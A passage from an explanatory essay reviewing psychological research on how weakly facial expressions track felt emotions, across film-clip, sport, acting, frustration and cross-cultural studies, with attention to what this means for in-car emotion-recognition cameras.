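The sad clips worked, with the typical participant rating their sadness at about 7.3 out of 9, but participants' faces barely moved. Converted back from the logarithms the researchers used, the typical score for negative expression was about 0.5 out of 100 during both the sad and the neutral clips, and about 1.7 during the frightening ones. The typical score for positive expression during the joyful clips was about 22. The researchers counted the highest of the software's sadness, fear and disgust scores as the negative expression, so a sad face that the software mistook for fear or disgust would still have raised the score. They suggest that people may need sadder or more personal material before their faces react. A driver who has just had bad news would have a stronger reason to react than someone watching news footage, but a driver in a low mood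 might not.

Women in the study smiled more strongly at the joyful clips than men did, although both reported about the same amount of joy.

Choi and colleagues started with 158 people and excluded ten. Three looked drowsy or kept covering their faces with their hands, and the other seven had implausibly high scores. When the researchers checked high scores by eye, they found that the software had mistaken eyebrow shape or makeup for sadness, naturally large eyes for fear, and the resting shape of a person's lips for disgust. Excluding such people is sensible in an experiment, but a carmaker could not exclude them as drivers.

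### Were the feelings too weak, or hidden?

Defenders of basic emotion theory mainly explain a missing expression by saying that the emotion was too weak to produce one or that the person suppressed it. They also blame poor methods. If any of these explanations accounted for most of the missing expressions, the low figures would reflect how the experiments were run rather than how closely emotions and facial expressions are linked.

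Reisenzein and colleagues doubt all three. Some of the experiments produced fairly strong emotions. For example, when people with a spider phobia had to approach a spider, most showed no part of the fearful face. EMG should reveal weak expressions that the eye misses, but it typically gives lower correlations between expression and feeling than visual observation does, probably because it also records irrelevant muscle activity. Even moderate amusement shows on the face. When researchers tested directly whether expressions match feelings more closely as the feelings get stronger, they found support for amusement but none for surprise or sadness.

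Suppression doesn't seem to explain the weak link between feeling an emotion and making the expected face. Most people have little reason to hide surprise or disgust when they are alone, yet the link was typically weak in solitary experiments too, for every emotion except amusement. Company often makes faces more expressive. For example, people laugh more at the same joke when a friend is present, even if they don't find it any funnier. The methods must also work to some extent, since practically the same ones give high correlations for amusement.

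Together, these arguments make it unlikely that weak or hidden feelings explain the whole gap, but such feelings could still explain much of it. The evidence on suppression is especially mixed for sadness and disgust. An audience sometimes increased expression of these emotions, sometimes reduced it and, for sadness, sometimes made no difference. Reisenzein and colleagues suggest that feeling an emotion without controlling the face may not be enough to produce the expected expression, and that some further condition, which they call "factor X", is also needed. They had looked for it only in surprise and hadn't found it. They also admit that no rival theory explains the whole pattern, which is partly why many researchers have kept the old theory.

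### Tennis players after a point

Sport provokes stronger feelings than film clips do. In *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, Fritsch, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) filmed 20 German and Danish tennis players, from regional to international level, in competitive matches. The players watched up to 40 rallies each with a researcher, usually the next day. For every rally they could remember, they said whether they had felt something positive, negative or nothing just after the point, and how strongly. They then rated the emotion they could see in their own behaviour on screen in the same way.

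Within each player, the correlation between the strength of the feeling and the strength of its expression was .58 after won points and .64 after lost ones. Both are about twice the average in the meta-analysis, which supports the view that comparing people with themselves reveals a closer link. Players were also more likely to see an expression when the feeling was stronger. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of feeling multiplied the odds by 2.11 after won points and 2.35 after lost ones. So weak feelings may explain more of the missing expressions on a tennis court than in the laboratory.

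Yet the players often did not show what they felt. They reported a positive feeling after 294 of the won points and saw no expression of it in 121 of those cases (41%). They reported 318 negative feelings after lost points and saw no expression in 77 cases (24%).

The reverse figures, which show how often an expression came with the matching feeling, are high. After won points, players saw a positive expression 176 times, and they had felt something positive in 173 of those cases (98%). After lost points, 240 of the 241 negative expressions came with a negative feeling. But the players reported positive feelings after 88% of the won points, so someone who always guessed "pleased" without watching the footage would have been right that often.

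A positive expression would be much weaker evidence of a positive feeling if that feeling were as rare as anger was for the driver in the earlier example, at 2% of occasions. Players saw a positive expression in 59% of the cases with a positive feeling and 7% of the cases without one. With a 2% base rate, a positive expression would therefore be correct about 14% of the time. The equivalent figure for negative expressions after lost points is about 38%. Both figures are rough, because the first rests on three false alarms and the second on one. They are still higher than the 5% for a driver who scowls at the average rate, so behaviour on court is probably a real clue to feelings, though a much less certain one than the 98% figure suggests.

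A cabin camera would also have less information than the players, who counted gestures, posture and shouting as well as facial expressions. The players only had to distinguish positive from negative. They also judged their own behaviour while remembering what they had felt, which probably made the two ratings more similar. Fritsch and colleagues had two students independently judge the footage, knowing who had won each point. Both students saw a positive expression after 31% of won points, and at least one did after 50%. Both saw a negative expression after 57% of lost points, and at least one did after 80%. So after roughly one point in five, only one of the students saw the emotion.

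### Actors who were trying to show it

Actors are a useful test because their job is to display emotion, so suppression can't explain a missing expression. Le Mau, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues studied 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. He had given professional actors detailed scenarios, such as a biker who comes out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his gleaming Harley. In most earlier experiments, ordinary people posed expressions in response to a single line, for example that somebody had insulted them and they were very angry.

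The researchers showed the scenarios, without the photographs, to 839 people and used their ratings to assign each scenario to one of 13 emotions. Three experts coded the actors' faces with FACS. The team then scored how well each actor's face matched the expected face. They doubled the number of action units the two faces shared, then divided by the number in the actor's face plus the number in the expected face. For example, if an actor's face contained AU 4, AU 7 and AU 25, and the expected face contained AU 4, AU 5, AU 7 and AU 23, they would share two units and the score would be (2 × 2) ÷ (3 + 4), or .57.

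The typical score was below .40 for most emotions. It was .50 for happiness and .44 for fear and surprise. Awe had the highest score, .63, but it was based on only two scenarios. Actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenarios, and about half of their scowls came in scenarios about something other than anger. When Le Mau and colleagues kept only the 444 scenarios that people had rated as strongly emotional, the average match was no higher (.30, compared with .32 for the full set).

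The researchers also tried an analysis that didn't start from the expected faces. An algorithm grouped the scenarios by their emotional ratings, and the researchers chose the grouping in which the faces within each group were most alike. This produced 80 groups, 34 of which had at least moderately similar faces. One of the 34 resembled the expected fear face and another a blend of fear and surprise, while the rest resembled none of the configurations that researchers usually study. Most of the groups with the most consistent faces contained only two to four photographs, though, so their consistency may reflect chance rather than a better set of categories.

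The photographs are weak evidence of how often angry people scowl in daily life, because nobody knows what the actors felt, and a photographer making a book may well prefer an unusual face to a textbook one. But they are evidence against the idea that the standard faces are what appears when people stop hiding their feelings, since skilled performers who had a detailed situation and good reason to be expressive mostly made other faces.

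### Many kinds of pleasure, and a lot of smiling

The figures could also be low because studies looked for the wrong emotions. Basic emotion theorists now study many more than six, and a finer list might match facial movements better. *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 22 positive emotions, including gratitude, relief, pride and schadenfreude.

The researchers asked 163 Dutch speakers aged 18 to 34 to prepare a memory of each emotion and then tell the stories alone on camera, which took about two and a half hours. Participants watched their own recordings and picked the two to five seconds in which they thought they had expressed each emotion most strongly. The researchers ran the resulting 3,541 clips through FaceReader, a program that detects 25 facial actions. A trained coder spent about 200 hours checking 264 of the clips by hand. The program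 agreed well enough with the coder on only ten of the 25 actions, so the researchers discarded the other 15. The discarded actions included the lowered brow, which any scowl detector depends on. With only one human coder, some of the disagreements may have been the coder's mistakes.

For each emotion, the researchers then checked whether any facial action was more common than across all 22 emotions. They found none for five emotions: admiration, awe, being moved, feeling respected, and *amae*, a Japanese term for the pleasure of being indulged by someone you depend on. Nine had a distinctive action other than a smile, such as raised eyebrows for hope and a raised chin for determination. Smiling was a distinctive action for the other eight, including amusement, elation and tenderness. Some emotions shared the same pattern, such as hope and inspiration, or tenderness and triumph.

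These results give basic emotion theorists some support, since a few positive emotions differed in ways that a theory could explain. The differences were small, however, as Manokara and colleagues acknowledge. People raised their chins in 74% of the determination clips, only 4% more often than across all the emotions. The biggest difference was for amusement, where people raised their cheeks in 90% of clips, 28% more often than across all the emotions. They smiled in 89% of the amusement clips, which was 21% more often. The researchers expect larger differences between positive and negative emotions.

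Participants smiled in 89% of amusement clips, which is very high reliability even considering that they chose their most expressive moments. But if that rate is 21% higher than the overall rate, they smiled in about 74% of all the clips, whatever pleasant experience they were describing. A smile therefore does little to distinguish amusement from gratitude or hope. The study included no unpleasant emotions, so it did not measure how often the same people would smile when frustrated.

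## What else can the same facial movement mean?

People smile when they lose a game, scowl when they are puzzled and raise their brows to greet a friend. Each of these would cause a false alarm in a system that labels smiles as happiness, scowls as anger and raised brows as surprise. When an emotion is rare, as anger was for the driver in the earlier example, false alarms easily outnumber correct detections. A carmaker would want to know how often false alarms happen, but researchers have mostly not counted them.

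### Counting scowls when nobody is angry

Most researchers who play a disgusting film to see whether the disgusted face appears don't report how often that face appears during, say, a funny film, so Barrett and colleagues had no overall figure for specificity.

In 1994, Erika Rosenberg and Paul Ekman compared the moments when viewers of a disgusting film clip reported an emotion with the other moments in the clip. According to Russell (2015), in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, the probability of the matching facial expression was 50% at the reported moments and 30% at the others. As a rough estimate, if a driver's angry face followed these rates and the driver was angry in 2% of minutes, the driver would be angry in only about 3% of the minutes with an angry face. The 30% is probably too high for ordinary driving, because the other moments also came from a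 disgusting film. Rosenberg and Ekman also failed to get the same result with a second clip.

The false-positive rate depends on what drivers are doing when they are not angry, so even better experiments would not produce one rate for all drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver who isn't angry scowls in 2% of ordinary minutes and in 30% of minutes spent facing a low sun. If the driver faces the sun for a tenth of the journey, the overall false-positive rate is 4.8%, close to the 5% in the earlier example. On a winter commute with the sun ahead half the time, the rate rises to 16%. If the driver is angry just as often on both journeys and still scowls in 25% of angry minutes, the chance that a scowl means anger drops from about 10% to 3%.

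### Scowls without anger, smiles without happiness

Barrett and colleagues note that people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. Squinting at bright light lowers the brows (AU 4) and tightens the eyelids (AU 7), and both movements are part of the standard angry face. On the scale Le Mau and colleagues used to compare actors' faces with the expected expressions, a squint with only these two movements would score .67 for anger. Professional actors portraying anger typically scored below .40.

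In a 2014 ultrasound study that Barrett and colleagues criticise, researchers saw 20-week-old fetuses knit their brows and called this an expression of distress. But the scan did not disturb the fetuses, their mothers were resting, and the fetuses also made smiling movements.

Russell gives the example of a close-up of the basketball player LeBron James, whose face coders would score as surprised. The full photograph shows him looking up at the hoop, so he presumably wasn't surprised. A driver who leans forward to look up at a traffic light may well make a similar face.

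The most closely studied facial movement that can wrongly suggest an emotion is the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and which Ekman links with real enjoyment. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people made it on purpose when they were not happy, and others in which it signalled friendliness or submission. In one study, preschool children made more of these smiles after failing at a task than after succeeding.

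Happy people don't always make the Duchenne smile either. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 made it in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

### The web form that made people smile

Frustration, which is probably common among drivers, produced one of the most striking mismatches. *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles* (Hoque, McDuff and Picard, 2012) compared acted frustration with real frustration. Rosalind Picard, the team's senior member, also co-founded Affectiva, so people in the industry have known about the problem for a long time.

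For the acted version, a cartoon character on a screen asked 15 employees of a large company to describe one of their most frustrating experiences and encouraged them to show the frustration in their faces and voices.

For the real version, 27 graduate students believed they were testing the usability of a web form. The screen showed a large timer and a made-up statistic that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The form rejected the date, then rejected a personal description for being shorter than 500 characters. The researchers had disabled copying, so the students could not paste in their earlier answers. The students then faced nearly impossible CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. Finally, they had to look into the camera and explain why, unlike most people, they had been too slow.

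Close to 90% of the students who reported being significantly frustrated smiled, whereas close to 90% of the people acting frustrated did not. Almost all the students also smiled when they later told a funny story, so the presence of a smile was almost useless for telling which state they were in.

The two groups differed in more than whether their frustration was real. One consisted of employees remembering an old annoyance, and the other of students explaining a fresh failure to a camera, which is embarrassing. The 90% is also the share of people who smiled, not the share of time they spent smiling, and some students gave a big smile at the start and then hardly smiled again. There were only 24 usable recordings of real frustration, so the percentage could easily be different in another group. But if anything like 90% of frustrated people smile, that is a serious problem for a system that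 counts a smile as a sign of pleasure.

Hoque and colleagues then tested whether the frustrated smiles differed from delighted ones. They took clips of 20 frustrated smiles that students had made while filling in the form and 14 delighted smiles they had made while watching a video of a laughing baby. Ten people who watched the clips without sound recognised 84% of the delighted smiles but only 54% of the frustrated ones. The best program, which used the way each smile changed from second to second, classified 92% of the clips correctly, including all the frustrated smiles. The delighted smiles were stronger and lasted about 14 seconds on average, compared with about 7 for the frustrated ones.

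This is good evidence that timing contains information that people overlook, but the 92% is not a reliable forecast for cars. Every delighted smile came from someone watching a video and every frustrated one from someone filling in a form, so the program may partly have learned to tell these activities apart. The researchers also tested it on each clip after training it on the other 33, which could include smiles by the same person. They acknowledged that this method can give optimistic results.

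### Faces as messages to other people

The students were alone in the room, so they can't have been smiling out of politeness to someone present. Hoque and colleagues suggested that the students may have been showing an imaginary listener that they were annoyed but putting up with it. This explanation is close to the behavioural ecology view, which Alan Fridlund developed and has defended with the psychologist Carlos Crivelli.

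Fridlund's view rests on an evolutionary argument. An animal that automatically showed its true feelings would be at a serious disadvantage, because its enemies could exploit its fear or strike first when it was about to attack. Evolution should therefore favour displays that get others to act in ways that help the animal making them. For Fridlund, a scowl is a warning that an attack may follow unless the other party gives way, a pout is a request for help, and a smile is an invitation to friendly contact. None of these requires a particular feeling. A bored shop assistant can smile at a customer to keep things friendly, and a parent who isn't angry can scowl at a child to stop them touching a hot pan.

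A facial movement doesn't have a fixed social meaning either. In the debate with Cordaro and colleagues, Fridlund argued that a smile's friendly effect depends on the setting, and that the same smile might do something else in another. The gasping face that Westerners take for fear serves as a threat in the Trobriand Islands. The behavioural ecology view therefore predicts that faces will be poor guides to emotion. They should be better guides to what the person will do next, or wants someone else to do, if the observer knows the setting.

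Scarantino, the moderator, asked why a face can't express both feelings and intentions. If happiness includes a readiness to be friendly, a face that expresses happiness also conveys a friendly intention. Fridlund replied that people can stretch the word "emotion" to fit any theory, including his own. Scarantino also raised a problem from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who compared an animal that announces its next move to a card player who shows an opponent their hand. If showing feelings puts an animal at a disadvantage, showing intentions should too. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to every display, because a threat that makes a rival back down saves both animals a fight.

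The view predicts that displays depend on the audience. In the 1970s, Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston watched people at bowling alleys to separate the effect of being happy on smiling from the effect of being with others. Russell reports that bowlers who had reason to be happy but were not interacting with anyone rarely smiled. The judo results fit this pattern too.

People do smile alone, though, and amusement shows on their faces even when they are alone in experiments. Fridlund argues that someone who is physically alone may still have an audience in mind. In his 1991 experiment, people watched a pleasant video. Those who believed a friend was watching the same video in another room smiled as much as those who sat with a friend. People who watched alone without that belief smiled less, although they did not report being less happy.

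An appeal to an imagined audience explains very little unless researchers test it experimentally. If every solitary smile counts as evidence of an imagined friend, no solitary smile can refute the theory. Russell makes the same complaint about Ekman's "display rules", the social rules that are supposed to explain why a happy person didn't smile, because a theorist can always invoke another rule. Fridlund's experiment avoids the problem because he changed what people believed about their friends and measured the effect.

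A driver alone in a car still has many possible audiences. Other drivers can sometimes see in, and the driver may be on the phone to a friend or rehearsing an argument with an absent boss. The car itself may be an audience, because people often treat computers as social partners, and are more likely to do so with a talking assistant than with a web form. If Fridlund is right, a driver should scowl more at a van driver who might look round than at roadworks, even when both make them equally angry. A driver may also smile at an assistant that has misheard the same address three times, just as the students smiled at the camera. If the system classified that smile as approval, the smile would not prompt it to correct the mistake.

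A car that reacts to drivers' faces could also change the expressions they make. Drivers who learn that scowling makes the car skip a song have a reason to scowl at songs they want to skip. A scowl would then be a poor sign of anger but a good sign of what the driver wants, which might be enough for choosing music. Nobody in these experiments was driving, so these ideas follow from the theory and still need testing.

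Keltner and Cordaro reply that intentions and feelings usually occur together. This is plausible for a scowl at a tailgater, but less so for the smiles at the web form.

### How people tell winners from losers

If one facial movement can have many causes, people presumably use other information to choose between them, though most think they can tell the cause from the face.

In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions* (2012), Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov used photographs of people at moments of extreme emotion, including professional tennis players who had just won or lost a point. Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) describes the first experiment, in which one group of 15 people saw only the faces, another saw only the bodies, and a third saw both. The two groups that saw bodies could tell good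 moments from bad ones, but the group that saw only faces did no better than chance.

The viewers didn't realise this. Of the people who saw both the face and the body, 53% said they had relied on the face. When the researchers described the pictures to another group without showing them, 80% said they would rely on the face alone, and nobody chose the body alone. In another experiment, the researchers put faces from one kind of moment on bodies from the opposite kind, such as a winner's face on a loser's body. People mostly judged the feeling by the body.

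Todorov compared an intense expression to music played so loudly that the speakers distort it. If he is right, the result may not apply to milder feelings such as irritation, which drivers feel more often than devastation. The result fits the findings of Fritsch and colleagues, in which tennis players recognised their own feelings well when they could use gestures and posture as well as the face.

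In *Thrill of Victory or Agony of Defeat?*, Aviezer, Messinger and colleagues (2015) coded 88 winners' faces and 88 losers' faces and found that the two sets were not identical. The table shows how often each movement appeared.

| Movement | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered brows (AU 4) | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| Raised cheeks (AU 6) | 52.3% | 39.8% |
| Smile (AU 12) | 27.3% | 10.2% |
| Wide-open mouth (AU 27) | 53.4% | 31.8% |

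Winners lowered their brows at least as often as losers did, so this movement, the main one in a scowl, did not indicate a loss. The differences in smiling and mouth opening were unlikely to be due to chance, and a formula based on these two movements sorted 65% of the faces correctly. The researchers told 25 viewers that the more expressive faces were more likely to belong to winners, which was true, told another 25 the opposite, and told a third 25 nothing. All three groups gave almost the same ratings and failed to tell winners from losers.

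Labellers who saw only these faces would mark many of the winners as unhappy, and a network trained on their labels would repeat the mistake. The images do contain some information about who won, so a network trained on the actual results might do better than people, as Hoque's program did with smiles.

FORRT's atlas of replications lists two attempts to repeat the 2012 experiments. It lists one from 2018 as a success, but the result it quotes is that people could tell winning bodies from losing ones, which is the less surprising half of the finding. It lists the other, *I react to bodies but not faces* (Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin, 2026), as mixed. That study found the original effect when people rated how positive or negative the images were, but only partly extended it to other tasks.

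### Judging a person nobody can see

In *Tracking the affective state of unseen persons*, Chen and Whitney (2019) masked a character's face and body in silent videos and asked viewers to track how pleasant and how activated the hidden character's feelings were. Viewers largely agreed with one another and judged successfully from the surroundings alone. They also needed the surroundings to judge accurately.

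In a later study, *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025) had 593 people rate still frames from 34 video clips. Some saw the whole scene, some only the character's face and body, and some only the surroundings. The average ratings of the whole scene correlated .79 with those of the character alone and .74 with those of the surroundings alone. Averaging these two sets of ratings raised the correlation to .90, so each contained information the other lacked. When the researchers had 124 people rate all three versions and analysed each person separately, the correlations fell to .55 for the character and .48 for the surroundings. The whole-scene ratings, which Ortega and colleagues call the "ground truth", are also viewers' opinions.

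The face alone may contribute less than these figures suggest, because the viewers also saw the body. Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) analysed six datasets in *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*. They found that the situation alone accounted for people's judgements as well as the face and situation together, and sometimes better, while the face alone was not enough to account for them.

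A system that reports only valence and arousal has the same problem. Russell had predicted that the face would at least show whether a feeling was pleasant, and that the rest would come from the situation. He reports that he was wrong, because the situation outweighed the face even for pleasantness.

In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett (2022) takes the more radical view that a facial movement has no emotional meaning until it combines with other signals, including the setting and the state of the observer's own body and mind. Many psychologists would say instead that the face has a meaning of its own, which the setting then adjusts. Barrett opens with a cropped photograph of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror, with furrowed brows, tightly shut eyes and a gaping mouth. The full picture shows Serena Williams celebrating a win over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

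She argues that even experiments with isolated faces supply a context, because they usually give people a short list of emotion words to choose from. Western participants pick the expected word about 85% of the time, but the list rarely includes "confusion" or "gastric discomfort". When they can answer more freely, people also take a scowl to mean sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone. This evidence is about what observers see in a scowl, so it can't establish how often hungry people scowl. It suggests that labels depend heavily on the options a developer gives the labellers.

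### Would more than a still face settle it?

Defenders of basic emotion theory can answer much of this evidence with Keltner and Cordaro's looser version of it. If expressions unfold over time and involve the whole body, a cropped photograph leaves out most of an expression, which would explain why people struggle to interpret what is left.

Keltner and Cordaro's best examples concern the smile. They say that pride combines a smile with a head tilted back and an expanded posture, while embarrassment combines a controlled smile with a lowered head and averted eyes. In love, the smile comes with long eye contact, a sideways tilt of the head and open-handed gestures. Each whole pattern might be specific to one emotion, even though the smile is not. The tennis experiments support their view that the body helps distinguish emotions, and the findings on frustrated smiles suggest that timing does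 too.

Scarantino asked whether the situation would override a full display of face, posture and voice as easily as it overrides a face alone. Keltner and Cordaro called it a "safe bet" that the effect would be weaker, but said experiments were needed to show how much weaker. Barrett would expect even the full display to change its meaning with the situation. Ortega's results are consistent with both positions, since people judged fairly well from a silent face and body but better when they could also see the scene.

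The reply is less helpful in a car. A camera can follow a smile over time, but driving restricts most of the other signals that Keltner and Cordaro describe. The seat and belt limit the driver's posture, their hands are on the wheel, and their eyes have to stay on the road. A driver who smiles, lowers their head and looks away may be embarrassed or may be checking their speed.

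## Do faces and emotions match up the same way across cultures and individuals?

Carmakers sell the same cars in dozens of countries, so a supplier that gives them all one emotion-recognition model assumes that a scowl means the same thing in Japan as in the United States, and the same thing on every driver. This is an assumption about generalisability, one of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues set. Most researchers have studied generalisability by showing photographs of faces to people around the world and asking what the faces express. These experiments test observers, so they are mainly evidence about observer labels, including whether a labelling team in one country would label a face the way people elsewhere would. Fewer researchers have filmed people in several cultures to see whether they make the same faces in the same situations.

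### The Fore and the short list

In the 1960s, Paul Ekman and Carroll Izard each began showing photographs of posed faces to people in different countries. Ekman (1993) recalled that the psychologist Silvan Tomkins advised both of them without telling either about the other, so their results were independent. Both found that people in literate cultures, Western and Eastern, mostly chose the same emotion word for the same face.

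But those people could have learned the expressions from films and magazines. Ekman and his colleagues therefore went to the Fore of New Guinea, who had seen very little of either. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) still described this work as the only evidence on the six emotions from a preliterate, visually isolated culture.

Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a chapter of an online textbook, reprints the main results of the 1969 study, in which people looked at a face and picked one of six words. Among the Fore who answered in their own language, 82% chose the expected word for the happy face, and between 44% and 54% did so for the fearful, disgusted and angry faces, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. But they most often called the sad face angry (56%) and the surprised face fearful (45%). A quarter called the fearful face angry, and a quarter called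 the angry face fearful.

In 1971, Ekman and Friesen told each adult a short story and asked which of three photographs matched it. In the fear story, a person sits alone in a house without a weapon while a wild pig stands in the doorway. In the anger story, a person is angry and about to fight. Between 82% and 87% of the adults picked the expected face for anger, and 86% to 100% did for happiness. For fear, 64% to 87% picked the expected face when neither of the other photographs showed surprise, but only 28% to 52% did when one of them showed surprise. Children chose from only two photographs, and 76% or more picked the expected one in every comparison.

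A short list of options raises these figures because people can guess. If a share *k* of people know the expected answer and everyone else guesses among *n* options, the score is *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ *n*. If 40% know the answer, the group would score 40% when people have to find their own words, 50% with six words to choose from, 60% with three photographs and 70% with two.

People can also do better than chance without recognising the emotion. The smile is the only pleasant face among the six, so anyone who knows that a visit from friends is good news can match it to the happiness story. Others rule out options or choose the least bad one. Someone who hears the pig story may choose the wide-eyed face because a person in that position would keep watching the pig. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues, 2020) lists several of these problems and cites an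 experiment in which this kind of task made even invented emotions look universal.

Ekman has defended the evidence at length. In *Facial expressions* (1999), he admits that he is not a disinterested commentator, and says most of the challenges treat any lack of total agreement as proof of cultural difference. That would be a poor argument, because on most faces the Fore agreed with Americans far more often than guessing would explain. Izard also found that people across literate cultures still agreed on most emotions when they chose their own words. The open question was whether people in a society with less exposure to the outside world would also agree when choosing their own words.

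### What the Hadza called the faces

Gendron, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues showed six posed faces to 43 Hadza and 45 American adults and let them label each face in their own words. The Hadza live in northern Tanzania and hunt and gather much of their food. The Americans gave the expected emotion word, or a synonym, 73% of the time, and the Hadza did so 24% of the time.

The table shows these answers next to those from 1969. The two teams used different photographs, and the 1969 team counted disgust and contempt together, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

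| Face and expected word | Americans, short list | Fore, short list | Americans, own words | Hadza, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, happiness | 97% | 82% | 78% | 44% |
| Scowl, anger | 69% | 50% | 69% | 67% |
| Pout, sadness | 73% | not given (56% chose anger) | 76% | 12% |
| Gasp, fear | 88% | 54% | 67% | 7% |
| Wrinkled nose, disgust | 82% | 44% | 69% | 0% |
| Wide eyes, surprise | 91% | not given (45% chose fear) | 76% | 15% |

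For the last four faces, the Hadza did no better than chance, which Gendron and colleagues set at 16%. The Americans did not do much worse without the list, so the task was not impossibly hard.

The Hadza matched the scowl with anger reliably enough to support the common view, but they also used their word for anger for the pout, the gasp and the wrinkled nose. Only 28 of the roughly 61 uses of the word were for the scowl. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the reason may be vocabulary, not faces. A dictionary of the Hadza language contains only 21 clear terms for mental states, so "anger" may have to describe a wide range of them.

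The Hadza often described what the face was doing instead of naming a feeling. For example, 42% called the pout "crying" and 58% called the smile "laughing" or "smiling". A basic emotion theorist could reasonably count "crying" as close to sadness, which would make the results fit the theory better.

In a second experiment, Gendron and colleagues used Ekman and Friesen's method, telling people a story and asking them to choose between two photographs of faces. On average, the Hadza now chose the expected face more often than chance. When one face was pleasant and the other unpleasant, 43 of 48 people did better than chance. When the two faces were matched in pleasantness and level of arousal, such as a scowl and a gasp, only 28 of 48 did. So people in very different societies may agree on whether a face looks pleasant but disagree on which unpleasant emotion it shows.

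Both methods can bias the results. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a forum post, points out that a task which supplies the concept of anger can't show that people already had it, while a task with no guidance may miss a real but loose pattern. The Hadza results are therefore better evidence against a strong, obvious link than against any link at all. Gendron and colleagues found eleven experiments in small-scale societies dating from 2008 onwards, of which four supported universality and seven found substantial variation.

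### A gasp that means attack

Many Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea see anger and threat in the gasping face that Westerners call fearful. In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society* (Crivelli, Russell and colleagues, 2016), 36 young people heard emotion words and, for each one, pointed to the matching face or to a card that meant "none of these". All of them matched happiness to the smile, and 53% matched sadness to the pout. For anger, 56% chose the gasping face and only 6% chose the scowl. Another 36 heard descriptions of intentions instead of emotions, and 69% of them chose the gasping face for a threat.

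Crivelli and colleagues retested an unexpected result with new participants and a different photographed model. They asked 58 Trobriand and 58 Spanish adolescents which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face, while the Spaniards' most common choice was the scowling face, at 47%. The researchers connect the result with the Māori haka, in which performers widen their eyes to intimidate an audience.

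The participants were young and the photographs showed Western faces, so Trobriand adults looking at Trobriand faces might answer differently. But the confusion between fear and anger also appears in Ekman's own data from the Fore, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one experiment.

In Japan, an important market for carmakers, people may read fear as surprise. Penn State's textbook describes a 1989 study by Matsumoto and Ekman in which 71% of American participants but only 31% of Japanese participants labelled photographs of fear as fear. Half the Japanese participants labelled them as surprise. Two models trained on the same photographs, one with American labels and the other with Japanese labels, would classify many of the faces differently, yet both could score as accurate when tested against local labels.

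### Six million videos

The best evidence for universality now comes from facial expressions that were not posed for experiments. Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries and test whether 16 types of facial expression tended to appear in the same contexts, such as weddings or sporting competitions, everywhere. Each type had its own pattern of contexts, and the patterns were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

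In the study described in Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India labelled 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long. The researchers used these clips to train a network to assign labels such as "pain", "doubt" and "triumph" to moving faces. A second network sorted 3 million videos into 653 contexts by what was visible. For another 3 million, the researchers determined the context only from the words attached to each video, so that the faces could not influence it. The pattern still appeared but was slightly weaker. For example, "amusement" faces went with practical jokes and "pain" faces with weightlifting.

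Yasmin Anwar wrote in a UC Berkeley press release that people from different cultures share about 70% of the facial expressions they use in different situations. This figure is easy to misread as a measure of how often a face appears, but the paper's abstract is about how similar the patterns are from region to region. Suppose that in every region a triumphant face appeared in 3% of sports clips and 1% of other clips. The pattern would be 100% preserved across regions even though 97% of sports clips contained no triumphant face.

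Barrett's main objection concerns the labels. The raters all came from one country and could choose only emotion words, such as "anger", and not descriptions, such as "scowl". The network therefore learned what those raters believed about faces. This is a strong objection to calling the faces "anger" or "awe". It does less damage to the finding that similar-looking faces turn up in similar situations around the world, because the same network, with the same biases, judged every region. (Whether such software treats faces of different races alike is a separate problem.)

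The researchers also did not measure what people felt. A wedding guest may smile out of joy, politeness or relief. Cowen accepts this, and told Scientific American that "we don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements". He added that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another.

An association between faces and contexts helps a viewer guess a person's situation from their face, but a driver's situation is already known. An in-car system needs to distinguish an angry commute from a calm one, and a study that compares weddings with weightlifting can't show whether faces reveal that difference.

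One way to reduce the labelling problem is to collect labels in each country. Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, had 5,833 people in six countries imitate faces from photographs and rate, in their own language, what each face expressed. They trained a network on the resulting 423,193 recordings to predict what people in each culture thought a facial movement meant, while ignoring what the person looked like. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, so the industry evidently knows that labels may not transfer between countries. The labels are still opinions about faces, but a system could assess a driver in Ethiopia using the opinions of Ethiopians.

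### The same faces, in different amounts

Studies that film people's expressions support basic emotion theory more than studies that ask people to judge photographs. Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 of the filming studies in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. They concluded that spontaneous expressions are broadly similar across cultures, especially for happiness, sadness and fear, but differ in intensity and frequency. They report that eight of the 14 studies of purely spontaneous expressions found some cultural difference, so the similarity is more in which movements people make than in how strongly or how often they make them.

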